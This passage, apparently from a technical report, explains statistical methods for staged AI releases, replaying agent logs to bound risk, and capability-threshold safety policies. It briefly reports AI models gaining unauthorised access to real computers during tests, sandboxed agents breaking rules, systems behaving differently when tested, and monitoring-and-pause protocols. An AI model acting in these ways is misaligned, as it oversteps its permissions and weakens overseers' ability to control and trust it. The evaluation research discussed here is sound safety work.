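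Before each stage, the method chooses the group size as follows:

1. Start from a prior, a probability distribution for the average outcome under each version, and update it with the results so far.
2. For a possible group size m, predict the cumulative cost after the coming stage, including the uncertainty about the cost of earlier stages.
3. Choose the largest m for which the probability of using up the budget is at most Δₜ, up to half of the users in that stage.

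If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the last step only requires solving a quadratic equation. Suppose that the budget is −100, outcomes have a variance of 1 under either version, and both priors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. For a first group of m users, the total effect then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2m + 2m²s². A normal variable has a 1.02% chance of falling more than 2.32 standard deviations below its mean, so m must satisfy:

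2.32 × √(2m + 2m²s²) ≤ 100

The first group can have about 259 users if s is 0.1, and about 140 if s is 0.2. The 2m term reflects chance differences between users, which partly cancel out in a larger group. The 2m²s² term reflects uncertainty about the versions themselves, and it grows with the square of the group size because a bad version harms all of its users.

Now suppose that each stage has 1,000 users and s is 0.1, so that 259 users got the new version in the first stage and 741 kept the old one. The size of the second group depends on the results:

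| Average outcome of exposed users in the first stage | Second group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 worse than the others | 136 |
| Same as the others | 371 |
| 0.1 better than the others | 500, the maximum |

In the first case, the exposed users have already lost about 26 of the 100 units, and the method expects further losses.

The conference version of *Balance Risk and Reward* predicts that the limits will relax if a new feature turns out to be safe, but they may not if the budget is small. In the example, the third, fourth and fifth groups shrink to 279, 185 and 127 users if the two versions keep performing equally well. This happens because the method counts chance variation among everyone exposed so far as a possible loss, and this total grows as more people use the system. A developer that wants to reach half of its users needs a larger budget, even for a harmless version.

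The budget also allows gains to offset losses. If 99 users each gain 1 unit and one user loses 99, the net loss is zero. Li and colleagues describe an extension that could count only losses, but it requires a model of how each user's two outcomes are related, which can't be observed directly, and it generally leads to smaller groups. They left numerical results for later work. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) avoids part of the problem by limiting the upper tail of each individual's cumulative cost, so that low costs for some people can't offset very high costs for others.

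### Experiments with staged releases

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. In one set of 5,000 runs, the budget was −500 and the tolerance 5%. About 1.2% of runs used up the budget, whether outcomes were normally distributed, correlated between versions, binary, or prone to extreme values. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the average effect in these runs was a gain or a loss, so it is unclear how demanding the test was.

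In another setting, the new version got worse at every stage. The method failed to keep the risk within 5% because it based each group's size on earlier, better results. Li and colleagues expected this failure, since their guarantee requires past results to be a fair or pessimistic guide to the next stage.

They also simulated a version that started out harmful and improved. With a small budget and a low tolerance, some releases never reached half the users. Saving part of the budget for later stages helped, because enough was left to expand quickly once the effect turned positive. An existing method from clinical trials, which assigns more people to whichever option looks better, did not stay within the budget. Depending on its settings, it started too fast or expanded too slowly.

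Li and colleagues then used summary figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one of them worked. Privacy rules blocked access to individual data, so they simulated the users. LinkedIn's actual schedule resembled the one their method produced with a budget of −1,500 and part of it held back. But the exposed users did at least as well as the others in all six stages, so the example can't show whether the method would have limited the losses from a harmful release.

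An earlier framework came from Uber. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, combined a continuous test for harm with a choice of three schedules:

- a fixed timetable, such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users;
- a schedule that exposes enough users to detect a harm of a stated size;
- a risk-based schedule that exposes as many users as possible while P(N × d ≤ −C) ≤ R, where N is the number of exposed users, d the average effect, C the tolerable loss and R the tolerable probability of exceeding it.

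The risk-based schedule resembles a loss budget, but it uses the same R at every stage instead of dividing a total tolerance among the stages. It therefore does not guarantee that the chance of ever exceeding C stays below R. It also leaves out the random variation between users that makes Li and colleagues' groups shrink.

Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on data from a real feature that had caused no harm. They split the users at random 200 times and either left the data unchanged or worsened one group's results by an average of 5%. They set R to 10% for the risk-based schedule.

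| Schedule | Hours to detect the harm | Hours to release a harmless feature fully | Harmful releases exceeding the tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Enough users to detect harm | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was the fastest, but in simulated data it exceeded the loss limit in about 10% of harmful releases, compared with 5% for the slow timetable. Zhao and colleagues consider a fixed timetable safe enough for most business uses and recommend starting with one.

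### Looking at the data repeatedly

A developer that tests a harmless new version for harm every day will eventually see apparent harm by chance. A standard 5% test applied once has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If every look has at least a 5% chance of producing a misleading signal, regardless of what happened before, a rule that acts on the first signal has at least a 63% chance of going wrong within 20 looks and is certain to go wrong eventually.

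Group-sequential tests correct for this by setting the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. With a single look, a difference of 1.96 standard errors triggers an alarm. With five looks, the Pocock design requires 2.41 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look, so the design rarely stops a release early but loses little sensitivity by the end.

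Always-valid tests let a developer check the results at any time without scheduling the checks in advance. Many of them use an e-process, a running measure of evidence of harm that starts at 1. If the version is harmless, the measure has no tendency to rise, whatever has happened so far. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. A developer that raises the alarm only when the measure reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

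Zhao and colleagues use a test of this kind. In their trials it made 168 hourly checks in a week, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% once they allowed for repeated observations from the same user. The test is less sensitive than one that checks the data only once. Their formula implies that the threshold never falls below about 3.04 standard errors, so the test needs about 2.4 times as many users to measure an effect with the same precision.

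For a hazardous AI system, a false alarm may be less serious than a missed harm, but these tests limit only false alarms. Zhao and colleagues note that the absence of an alarm may only mean that there were too few users. A more cautious developer could instead require enough evidence of safety before enlarging the release.

Cho and Sun reverse it in this way, though they study the release of an AI system's individual outputs rather than the launch of models. In their case study, a model writes a program, an automatic checker scores it on 30 tests, and the model tries again, up to ten times. The default assumption is that the model can't solve the task. Their rule compares each score with those of earlier programs that scored well but were wrong, and releases a program only when the accumulated evidence against that assumption reaches 1/α. They used 70 hidden tests to determine which programs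 were correct.

| Release rule | Wrong releases on 30 tasks the model never solved | Releases on 148 tasks it solved at least once | Average attempt at release, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence, α = 10% | 0% | 77.0% | 6.3 |
| Model's own confidence | 76.7% | 78.4% | 2.0 |
| Stable high score | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.5 |

Zero errors in 30 tasks is weak evidence of a low error rate, since a true rate of up to 9.5% would also be compatible with it. In one of the 30 tasks, a wrong program kept scoring 0.967, and the evidence for release rose by about 18.5% with each attempt, reaching 5.5 after ten. It would have passed the threshold of 10 on the fourteenth. This task violated the guarantee's assumption that a task the model can't solve does not keep producing such high scores.

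To apply the method to whole models, a developer would need a similar collection of launches that looked safe and then caused harm, and comparable releases are scarce. The same weakness could recur, because the method may count each quiet week of the same kind of use as fresh evidence even though it adds no new information.

### Harms an early group may not show

A staged release can miss harm that takes longer to appear than a stage lasts. If each of five stages lasts a week and the harm takes six weeks to emerge, the release reaches everyone before the first case appears. The developer can lengthen the stages or look for early signs, such as attempts to get around a safeguard, though these signs help only if they predict the later harm.

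A stage without incidents does not rule out rare catastrophes. If none of 259 users has an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 87, at 95% confidence. Even if none of 100,000 users has one, the rate could be 3 in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 incidents among 100 million users.

A loss budget does not solve this. Suppose one user in 100,000 causes an incident with a loss of 10,000 units, a hundred times the budget. In the five-stage example, 1,221 users get the new version if the results look equal throughout, so the chance of an incident among them is about 1.2%. This is well below the 5% tolerance for using up the budget, but that tolerance does not limit the size of the loss. A full release to a million users would cause about ten such incidents. Farsang, Mineiro and Zhang (2023), in *Mitigating Tail Catastrophe in Steered Database Query Optimization with Risk-Averse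 Contextual Bandits*, warn of a similar problem: learning algorithms with only average-case guarantees may produce worse extreme results in exchange for a better average.

A comparison between customers, like a count of incidents at customers, can miss harm to everyone else, however common that harm is. Suppose the 259 exposed customers use a new AI system to send fraudulent messages, and the public loses 10 units to each of these customers. The total loss is 2,590 units, about 26 times the budget. But the victims may not be customers, and those who are customers are as likely to have the old version as the new one. The measured difference is therefore zero, and the method enlarges the release.

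Li and colleagues assume that no user's outcome depends on which version other users have. A developer could instead assign versions at random to whole organisations or regions and record harm to everyone in them. This helps if harm stays local, as it might with a system for scheduling hospital staff, but fraud and computer break-ins can harm people in other organisations or regions. Randomising by group also leaves far fewer units to compare.

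Misuse can depend on a handful of people. If 20 of a million customers would use a system to plan a serious crime, a random 1% of customers has an 82% chance of including none of them. A random 20% will almost certainly include at least one, but that person may need months to prepare, or may wait until the developer is closely monitoring fewer users. A developer that begins with well-known companies instead of a random group is even less likely to include such people. Early results are then weak evidence about later users, because the two groups are not exchangeable. Testers who deliberately try to misuse the system can show what misuse is possible, but not how many people will attempt it.

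### GPT-2 and the debate over frontier models

Staged release became a prominent idea in AI with GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI published over nine months in 2019. OpenAI released the weights of a version with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It wanted time between releases to analyse risks and benefits, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months unless it changed its mind because of misuse or a partner's findings.

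This was very different from giving one system to a growing share of users, because everyone could download each version, there was no comparison group, and OpenAI couldn't recall copies. The versions also differed in ability, so a lack of misuse of a small model was weak evidence about whether a larger one would be misused. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as outputs became more reliable and coherent.

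By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, although it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had also learned that people found the model's text convincing and that further training could adapt the model for misuse (Synced, 2019). The delay gave researchers time to study these dangers, but it is unknown whether it prevented any harm.

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, staged release now usually starts with a small group of users or a limited set of functions. For example, OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several related proposals. Solaiman describes a range of options from fully closed to fully open, Shevlane recommends controlled interfaces that let a developer monitor users and revoke access, and Seger and colleagues prefer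 staged or restricted access to unrestricted release of the most capable models. One technical expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research first, then offering access through an interface, and releasing the weights last.

Supporters of staged release argue that no laboratory test covers everything real users will do, and that a developer can still repair or withdraw a hosted model after a small release. A gradual release also gives others time to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws a new model can find. These benefits are greatest when the developer's own tests are unreliable or when the new model is much more capable than anything already available.

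Critics reply that most new models improve only slightly on existing ones, so a small release teaches the developer little. If the developer already tests thoroughly and monitors all its users, extra stages may only add delay. Meanwhile, people outside the first group go without the benefits, and the developer decides who gets them first. An uneventful first stage can also give false reassurance and create pressure to release a model widely, even if the feared harm could not have shown up yet.

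The objection about small improvements is weaker when a model is close to being able to help with a catastrophic attack, because a small gain in ability can then matter a great deal. But such harm is rare and may depend on a few people, so releasing the model to a random early group is a poor way to detect it. It may be more useful to stage the release by function than by user. A developer could give everyone the ordinary functions and withhold those most open to misuse, such as the ability to retrain the model, until the developer has shown that its safeguards withstand determined attacks.

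## Bounding the risk of a new version from existing records

A completed staged release gives a developer evidence about the version it released. If the developer then retrains the system, the new version has no incident record. Another staged release would expose users to the risk the developer wants to measure, and new laboratory tests cost money and may not resemble real use. The old version's records already exist, so it makes sense to check first what they establish about the new version. Sometimes they are enough for a decision, and otherwise they show which cases still need testing.

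The answer is usually a range, which statisticians call the identified set. It contains every value of the risk that is compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. In the invented record of 200 systems, the range of 6% to 86% for high scorers under open release was an identified set.

Suppose a retrained version has the same measured performance as the version in an earlier trial and gives the same output in 90% of cases. In the trial, 4% of those cases ended in harm. In the other 10% of cases, nobody has tried the new version's output. The total risk is between 0.9 × 4% = 3.6%, if these untried outputs never lead to harm, and 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.6%, if they always do.

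This range is 10 percentage points wide because the two versions differ in 10% of cases. More data on the old version would make the 4% more precise but wouldn't change the width. A developer that tolerates a risk of 15% can approve the new version, and one that tolerates only 3% must reject it. A developer with a limit of 5% can't decide until it finds out whether the rate of harm in the 10% of cases where the versions differ is below 14%.

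### From one trialled model to the next

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst derive such ranges for software that advises people, like a model that alerts doctors to possible sepsis. Their data come from a trial in which researchers randomly assign hospitals to one of several models or to none. Unlike a drug, a model changes often, and a new trial for every update would be slow and expensive.

For a patient with readings X, a model π gives an output π(X), either an alert or no alert. The model also has a measured performance m, such as its accuracy on a test set. Y(a, m) is the outcome the patient would have if a model with performance m gave output a. For a new model e, Chen and Oberst want to know the average outcome:

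E[Y(πₑ(X), mₑ)]

Performance is part of the potential outcome because it affects users' trust. Doctors who have seen many false alarms may ignore an alert that they would have acted on if it came from a better model. Because of this effect, researchers could not evaluate every future alerting model with a single trial that gave some hospitals a system that always alerts and others a system that never does. The trial would cover both outputs for every kind of patient, but doctors would soon stop listening to the system that always alerts.

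Positivity fails in these trials because a model always gives the same output for the same readings. Researchers could issue some alerts at random, but that would undermine doctors' trust. Chen and Oberst rely on three other assumptions instead:

- **Performance monotonicity.** For the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. If m₁ < m₂, then Y(a, m₁) ≤ Y(a, m₂).
- **Neutral action.** One output, such as "no alert", leaves doctors to act as they would without a model. The outcome then doesn't depend on the model's performance.
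- **Bounded outcomes.** The outcome has a known worst and best value, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

Performance monotonicity does not imply that a more accurate model is better overall, because such a model may alert doctors to different patients.

A trial of two models with different performance can refute the first two assumptions. Researchers compare outcomes among patients for whom both models gave the same output. If these patients did worse under the better model, by more than chance can explain, performance monotonicity is false. If outcomes differed by more than chance can explain when both models gave the neutral output, the neutral-action assumption is false. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* notes that an assumption may hold for the trialled models and fail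 for a later one. The tests also compare averages, while the assumptions concern every individual.

The range for each kind of patient depends on what the trial contains:

| New model's output | Lowest average outcome | Highest average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as with some trialled model | Trial average | Trial average |
| Alert, as with a trialled model of equal performance | Trial average | Trial average |
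| Alert, as with worse-performing models only | Average under those models | Best possible |
| Alert, as with better-performing models only | Worst possible | Average under those models |
| Alert, as with both worse and better models | Average under the worse ones | Average under the better ones |
| An output no trialled model gave | Worst possible | Best possible |

Averaging over all patients gives the bounds for the new model. Chen and Oberst prove that, when each comparison uses the trialled model closest in performance, nobody can narrow the bounds without further assumptions. This is because, for any trial data that satisfy the assumptions, two causal models fit the data equally well, and one gives the lower bound while the other gives the upper bound.

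In the invented example, the range depends heavily on the two versions performing equally. If the retrained version measures slightly better than the old one, the 4% becomes a maximum for the cases in which they agree, and the range widens to between 0% and 13.6%. If it measures slightly worse, the 4% becomes a minimum and the range runs from 3.6% to 100%, unless some of the shared outputs are neutral. Two versions rarely perform exactly equally, so a developer would usually have to argue that the difference is too small to affect users.

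A trial arm without any model helps only with patients for whom the old model raised an alert and the new one does not. Outcomes at the hospitals in that arm show how such patients fare without an alert. If the new model raises alerts for patients whom no trialled model flagged, the trial contains no comparable cases.

Chen and Oberst illustrate the method with 5,000 simulated patients in four equally common groups. Group 1 is the most likely to develop a disease and group 4 the least likely. The values they chose for the simulation imply these results:

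| Model | Alerts for groups | Accuracy | True survival | Range from trial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trialled: no model | none | 32.5% | 30.0% | observed |
| Trialled: first model | 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | observed |
| Trialled: second model | 3 and 4 | 37.5% | 56.9% | observed |
| New: wide alerts | 2, 3 and 4 | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| New: most accurate | 1 and 2 | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

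The most accurate model is the worse of the two new ones. It alerts doctors to patients in group 1, whom they are already watching, so an alert raises those patients' survival by only about 10 percentage points, compared with about 50 in the other groups. The two models' ranges don't overlap, so a hospital could choose correctly between them without another trial. It would also know that the model with wide alerts beats every option in the original trial.

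The result depends on the trial having included two models that alerted doctors to different patients. Chen and Oberst recommend designing trials this way, so that later versions are more likely to agree with at least one trialled model. The method still needs a randomised trial. It also reduces a model's performance to a single number, even though users may trust a model for some tasks and not for others.

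### Replaying the log of an AI agent

Few AI developers have run a trial like this, but many keep detailed logs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies what an organisation can learn from such logs before it changes an AI agent already in use. The log records each task step by step as an episode. In the main example, the agent has been free to run any command, and the organisation is considering a rule that intervenes when a command looks risky.

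The organisation replays each episode up to the first step at which the new rule would have acted differently from the old one. Each episode then falls into one of three groups:

- **The change makes no difference.** The log already contains the outcome.
- **The change stops the episode.** The log cannot show what follows a stop, so the organisation has to declare how it counts one. In the study, the task counts as failed, earlier harm still counts, and no later harm occurs.
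- **The episode continues differently.** For example, the rule refuses a command and the agent tries another. Nobody has recorded what happens next.

The risk under the change is the sum of the harm in these three groups. Suppose a log has 1,000 episodes, and in those that continue differently, any harm occurred after the point where the rule would have intervened.

| Effect of the change | Episodes | Harmful in the log | Harmful after the change |
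|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 14 | 14 |
| Stops the episode | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Continues differently | 100 | 12 | 0 to 100 |

The risk is now 6.6%, and under the change it would lie between 2.4% and 12.4%.

Counting the 10 in the middle row requires a log that records when each harm occurred. Of the 40 harmful episodes that the rule would have stopped, the harm had already occurred in 10, and the rule would have prevented it in the other 30. If the log records only whether an episode was harmful, the number in which harm came before the stop could be anything from 0 to 40, and the range widens to between 1.4% and 15.4%. Collecting more episodes logged the same way wouldn't remove this uncertainty.

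Zhao and colleagues prove that, for episodes that a change leaves alone or stops, a log is sufficient only if any two episodes that look identical in it would contribute equally to the result. They also measured how much the upper bound on harm rises when the log omits timing. In a test with 300 episodes, they could certify with 95% confidence that harm under a stopping rule was at most 6.4% when the log recorded harm step by step. Without the timing, the lowest upper bound they could certify was 15.9%. With a second log, the bounds were 5.1% with timing and 11.1% without it.

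### Invariance and no anticipation

Replay relies on two assumptions that can't be confirmed from the log alone. One is invariance, which means that everything the change leaves in place keeps working as it did when the log was made. The agent, its tools, its users and the software that runs it must all stay the same. An outside supplier can break this assumption by updating a model without changing its name, even if the organisation has changed nothing else.

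Under no anticipation, a coming change does not affect anything that happens before it takes effect. Customers who hear that a developer will restrict a function in March may use it more heavily in February, so their earlier behaviour is a poor guide. When Zhao and colleagues announced the new rule in the agent's instructions, 181 of 400 episodes ended in an abort, more than the replay of logs without the announcement had predicted. A system that behaves differently when someone is testing it creates a similar problem.

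If either assumption fails, the organisation has to model the additional change or accept that the replay doesn't describe it. Comparing live runs with and without an announcement can show that the no-anticipation assumption fails, but only after someone has made those runs.

### Rerunning only what the log leaves open

Zhao and colleagues tested their method in a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent carried out tasks by typing commands. They counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke declared rules, for example by connecting to a network or deleting files outside its workspace. They logged about 49,000 episodes across 16 runs. For eight of the nine runs they registered in advance, they fixed the sample, the analysis and the acceptable margin of error before starting.

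The main test used a log of 7,200 episodes and two proposed rules, each of which would refuse certain commands and let the agent try again. Approval of a rule required showing, with 95% confidence for each figure, that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%.

| | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the rule would intervene | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
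| Harm, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision, with reruns or live runs | reject | approve |

The log was large but not enough on its own to make either decision. The researchers had saved a copy of the sandbox before every step that looked risky, so they could restore it and run only the part of each episode that would have gone differently. This took 15% of the agent calls they used to test both rules live, and half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably. They chose the size of that smaller test afterwards, and neither comparison counts the calls used to produce the original log.

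The shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have given an estimated harm of 24.5% under the first rule, just inside the limit. Relying on that estimate would have meant approving a rule that failed in the live runs.

If the change leads the agent into situations that the log doesn't cover, the g-formula can estimate the missing risk from similar situations elsewhere in the log, provided everything the agent saw in them was recorded. Otherwise the organisation must rerun the affected cases, or a random sample of them, or keep the wide range for the risk.

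Reruns can save many live runs because they concentrate on the uncertain cases. In the earlier example, the retrained version agrees with the old one in 90% of cases, and the log shows that these cases contribute 3.6% to the total risk. To keep the total below the 5% limit, the harm rate in the other 10% must be below 14%. If that rate is 8%, the total risk is 4.4%. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the smallest average number of runs needed to establish that the risk is below the limit. If the developer can rerun the tasks, treats the 3.6% as exact and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction, the formula gives about 150 reruns, compared with about 6,700 live runs without the log.

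These figures assume that a restored case behaves exactly like the original. If restoration can shift the harm rate by up to 3 percentage points, the minimum rises to about 530 reruns. If it can shift the rate by 6 points or more, no number of reruns is enough, because the shift could account for the whole difference between 8% and 14%.

The result of a rerun therefore depends on its starting conditions. In another experiment, one agent began a task and a second took over its workspace. Measured harm was 17.8% when the second agent started in a clean workspace, compared with 11.5% in the full sequence. It was just under 12% when the second agent started from saved copies of the first agent's workspace.

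The experiments used fairly small models from one family, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. In all four comparisons of this kind, harm in the live runs was slightly higher than predicted from the reruns. The differences were within the margins set in advance, but a developer close to its limit should allow for them.

Zhao and colleagues ran a new model on the recorded inputs of 99 episodes. It reproduced none of them, while the old model reproduced all 99. The log alone therefore could not determine the new model's outcomes, and finding them would have required rerunning every episode from the beginning or making some further assumption.

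Long tasks make full agreement unlikely. If a retrained agent takes the same action as the old one at 99% of steps, and differences occur independently, it will reproduce a 40-step episode about 67% of the time. If it agrees at 90% of steps, that falls to about 1.5%. An agreement rate of 90% over whole cases, as in the invented example, is plausible for a model that chooses between "alert" and "no alert", but much less so for a coding agent.

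### Which evidence to discard after retraining

Some evidence still applies after retraining, even if every output changes. A developer may still know how many customers have tried to commit fraud, how quickly its staff respond to a warning, and how much a typical break-in costs, as long as the new version doesn't alter these. The developer needs a way to track what each piece of evidence depends on.

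Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this purpose. Each entry records a claim, the test that supports it, and the exact configuration under test, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. It also states when the evidence needs review and which components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how important that component is to it and how large the change is:

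| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing permission until a deadline, but it cannot support a new decision. If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved". It could still be true, but nobody may treat it as established.

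Srivastava applies the register to an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. No excess payment went through in 60 deliberate attempts to make the agent exceed its refund limit, so the two-sided 95% interval for the rate of excess payments in such attempts lies below 6%. After a major change of model, this evidence is no longer valid. Evidence that customers can't see each other's accounts needs a retest, one monitoring drill needs a review, and a drill that doesn't depend on the model remains valid.

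Whether an old result still counts depends largely on how people classify the components. In this example, a server outside the model enforces the refund limit, so a developer might classify the model as relevant to that evidence rather than critical. A retest would then be due, but the old result could support the existing permission until the retest is done. Srivastava's rules guard against people listing no dependencies to avoid work, because any change larger than a patch triggers a retest of an entry that lists none.

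A developer could make twenty small changes to a model, none of which requires more than a review, and end up with a system very different from the one it tested. Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

He describes the register and the other elements he considers specific to R-BED as untested. The categories in the table are illustrative defaults, and nobody has shown that they separate evidence that remains valid after a change from evidence that doesn't. The register is meant to prevent a developer from counting old results as new ones, and it doesn't estimate the new version's risk.

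To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure. Suppose it ran 2,900 on the old version and 95 on the new one, all without a failure. If it pools them, it appears to have reached the target. But if the old trials no longer apply, the 95 new ones show only that the rate is below about 3.1%.

### When the range is too wide to decide

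A developer who finds a range of 3.6% to 13.6% too wide to be useful can get a single figure of 4% by assuming that the rate of harm is also 4% in the cases where the new version differs. But nobody has tried the new version's outputs in those cases, and the cases are unlikely to be typical, because developers often retrain a system to change its behaviour in difficult cases.

The objection is still a reasonable one. Zhang and colleagues, including Chen and Oberst, call the earlier bounds "extremely wide" in some of their own tests. They narrow the bounds by assuming that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also revise performance monotonicity, which they consider unlikely to hold outside a narrow range of settings. Users who trust a model more will benefit more when it is right but may suffer more when it is wrong.

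Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using data on defendants from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. They simulated how judges would respond to alerts and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Change to the alerting model | Earlier range, width | New range | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for an alert | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| New risk score, same threshold | 0.36 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 |

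The trialled model had raised alerts for 28% of defendants. The two new models did so for 80% and 46%, so many of their alerts had no counterpart in the trial. The new method narrowed both ranges by more than half, but it requires someone to establish afterwards which outputs were correct. That may be possible for a diagnosis but is harder for a coding agent, which can complete a task in many acceptable ways. Because the researchers simulated the judges, the test can't show whether real judges would satisfy the new assumptions.

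Bounds are least useful for rare and severe incidents. If a developer tolerates a risk of only 0.1%, it can't approve a new version from old records alone unless the two versions differ in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and almost any retraining will change more cases than that.

The old records can still reduce the testing needed. Suppose the versions agree in 90% of cases, and the records establish that those cases never lead to an incident. The developer then only has to show that the risk in the other 10% is below 1%, which takes 299 reruns without an incident instead of 2,995. In practice the old records will leave some uncertainty about the 90% too, so the developer will need more than 299. The reruns must also be able to reveal the incident, and rerunning an ordinary customer's task won't show what a criminal would do with the new version.

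## Deciding by thresholds and safety cases

Existing records are little help in predicting an incident that has never happened, such as an AI system attacking a power grid. Developers of the most capable systems therefore base many decisions on what a system can do. They set a capability threshold in advance and test each new version against it. If a version crosses the threshold, they must strengthen its safeguards or pause. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists companies' commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready.

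OpenAI defines its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

### Why developers use thresholds

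A developer can measure a system's abilities before anyone outside the company has used it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, so OpenAI had no earlier Critical models whose incidents it could count. Any estimate of the probability of an incident would have rested mainly on guesses, and a precise figure can hide how weak they are. A capability test can still rule out some incidents. If a model can't find unknown flaws in well-protected software, it can't break into a company by exploiting one it has found, however many people use it. A threshold also commits the developer before it knows how much a delay will cost.

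But to decide where a threshold should lie and which safeguards are enough, a developer still needs some idea of how likely harm is. When OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", it was claiming that the probability of severe harm was low enough, but it didn't give that probability.

Capability thresholds also leave out what a system tends to do. In 2026, several models made by Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, but still finds the most worrying behaviour hard to identify before release.

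### The risk under a threshold rule

A threshold rule is a dynamic strategy, like the heart rate rule for a caesarean. Write Cₖ for the measured capability at decision moment k, Sₖ for the measured strength of the safeguards, and c and s for the two thresholds. A simple rule d is then:

- deploy if Cₖ < c or Sₖ ≥ s;
- otherwise pause.

The risk under this rule is P(Yₕ(d) = 1 | X₀), the same kind of estimand as for the heart rate rule. In principle, a forecaster can estimate it by working out how often each branch of the rule will apply and how risky each branch is.

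Suppose 300 of 1,000 new versions have a dangerous ability. A dangerous version has a 10% chance of causing an incident within a year of release under ordinary safeguards and a 2% chance under strong ones. The other 700 never cause one. The capability test is positive for 90% of the dangerous versions and 10% of the others. If the same test is read more cautiously, so that a version counts as dangerous unless the results rule it out, 98% of the dangerous versions are flagged, but so are 40% of the others.

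| Strategy | Incidents per 1,000 versions | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safeguards for every version | 30 | 3.0% |
| Strong safeguards if the test is positive | 5.4 + 3 = 8.4 | 0.84% |
| Strong safeguards unless the test rules out the ability | 5.9 + 0.6 = 6.5 | 0.65% |
| Strong safeguards after only half of the positive tests | 2.7 + 13.5 + 3 = 19.2 | 1.9% |

Under the ordinary threshold rule, 3 of the 8.4 incidents come from the 30 dangerous versions that the test missed. The cautious reading prevents most of these, but the developer has to fit strong safeguards to 280 harmless versions instead of 70.

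OpenAI took the cautious approach with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September.

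The last row of the table shows how much depends on whether the developer keeps to its rule. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Forecasting under the new rule therefore requires predicting rivals' progress too. In the invented example, a developer that applies strong safeguards only when it has a lead, and has a lead half the time, faces the 1.9% risk. One argument for the change is that a pause may do little to reduce society's risk if it sends customers to a less careful rival.

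*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that monitors a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

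This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it is specific enough for a forecaster to model. Even if everyone meets the targets, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause. Nearly all of that delay comes before the decision to pause, because OpenAI can halt a task within seconds of deciding to. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, and any calculation of the best rule would have to include this.

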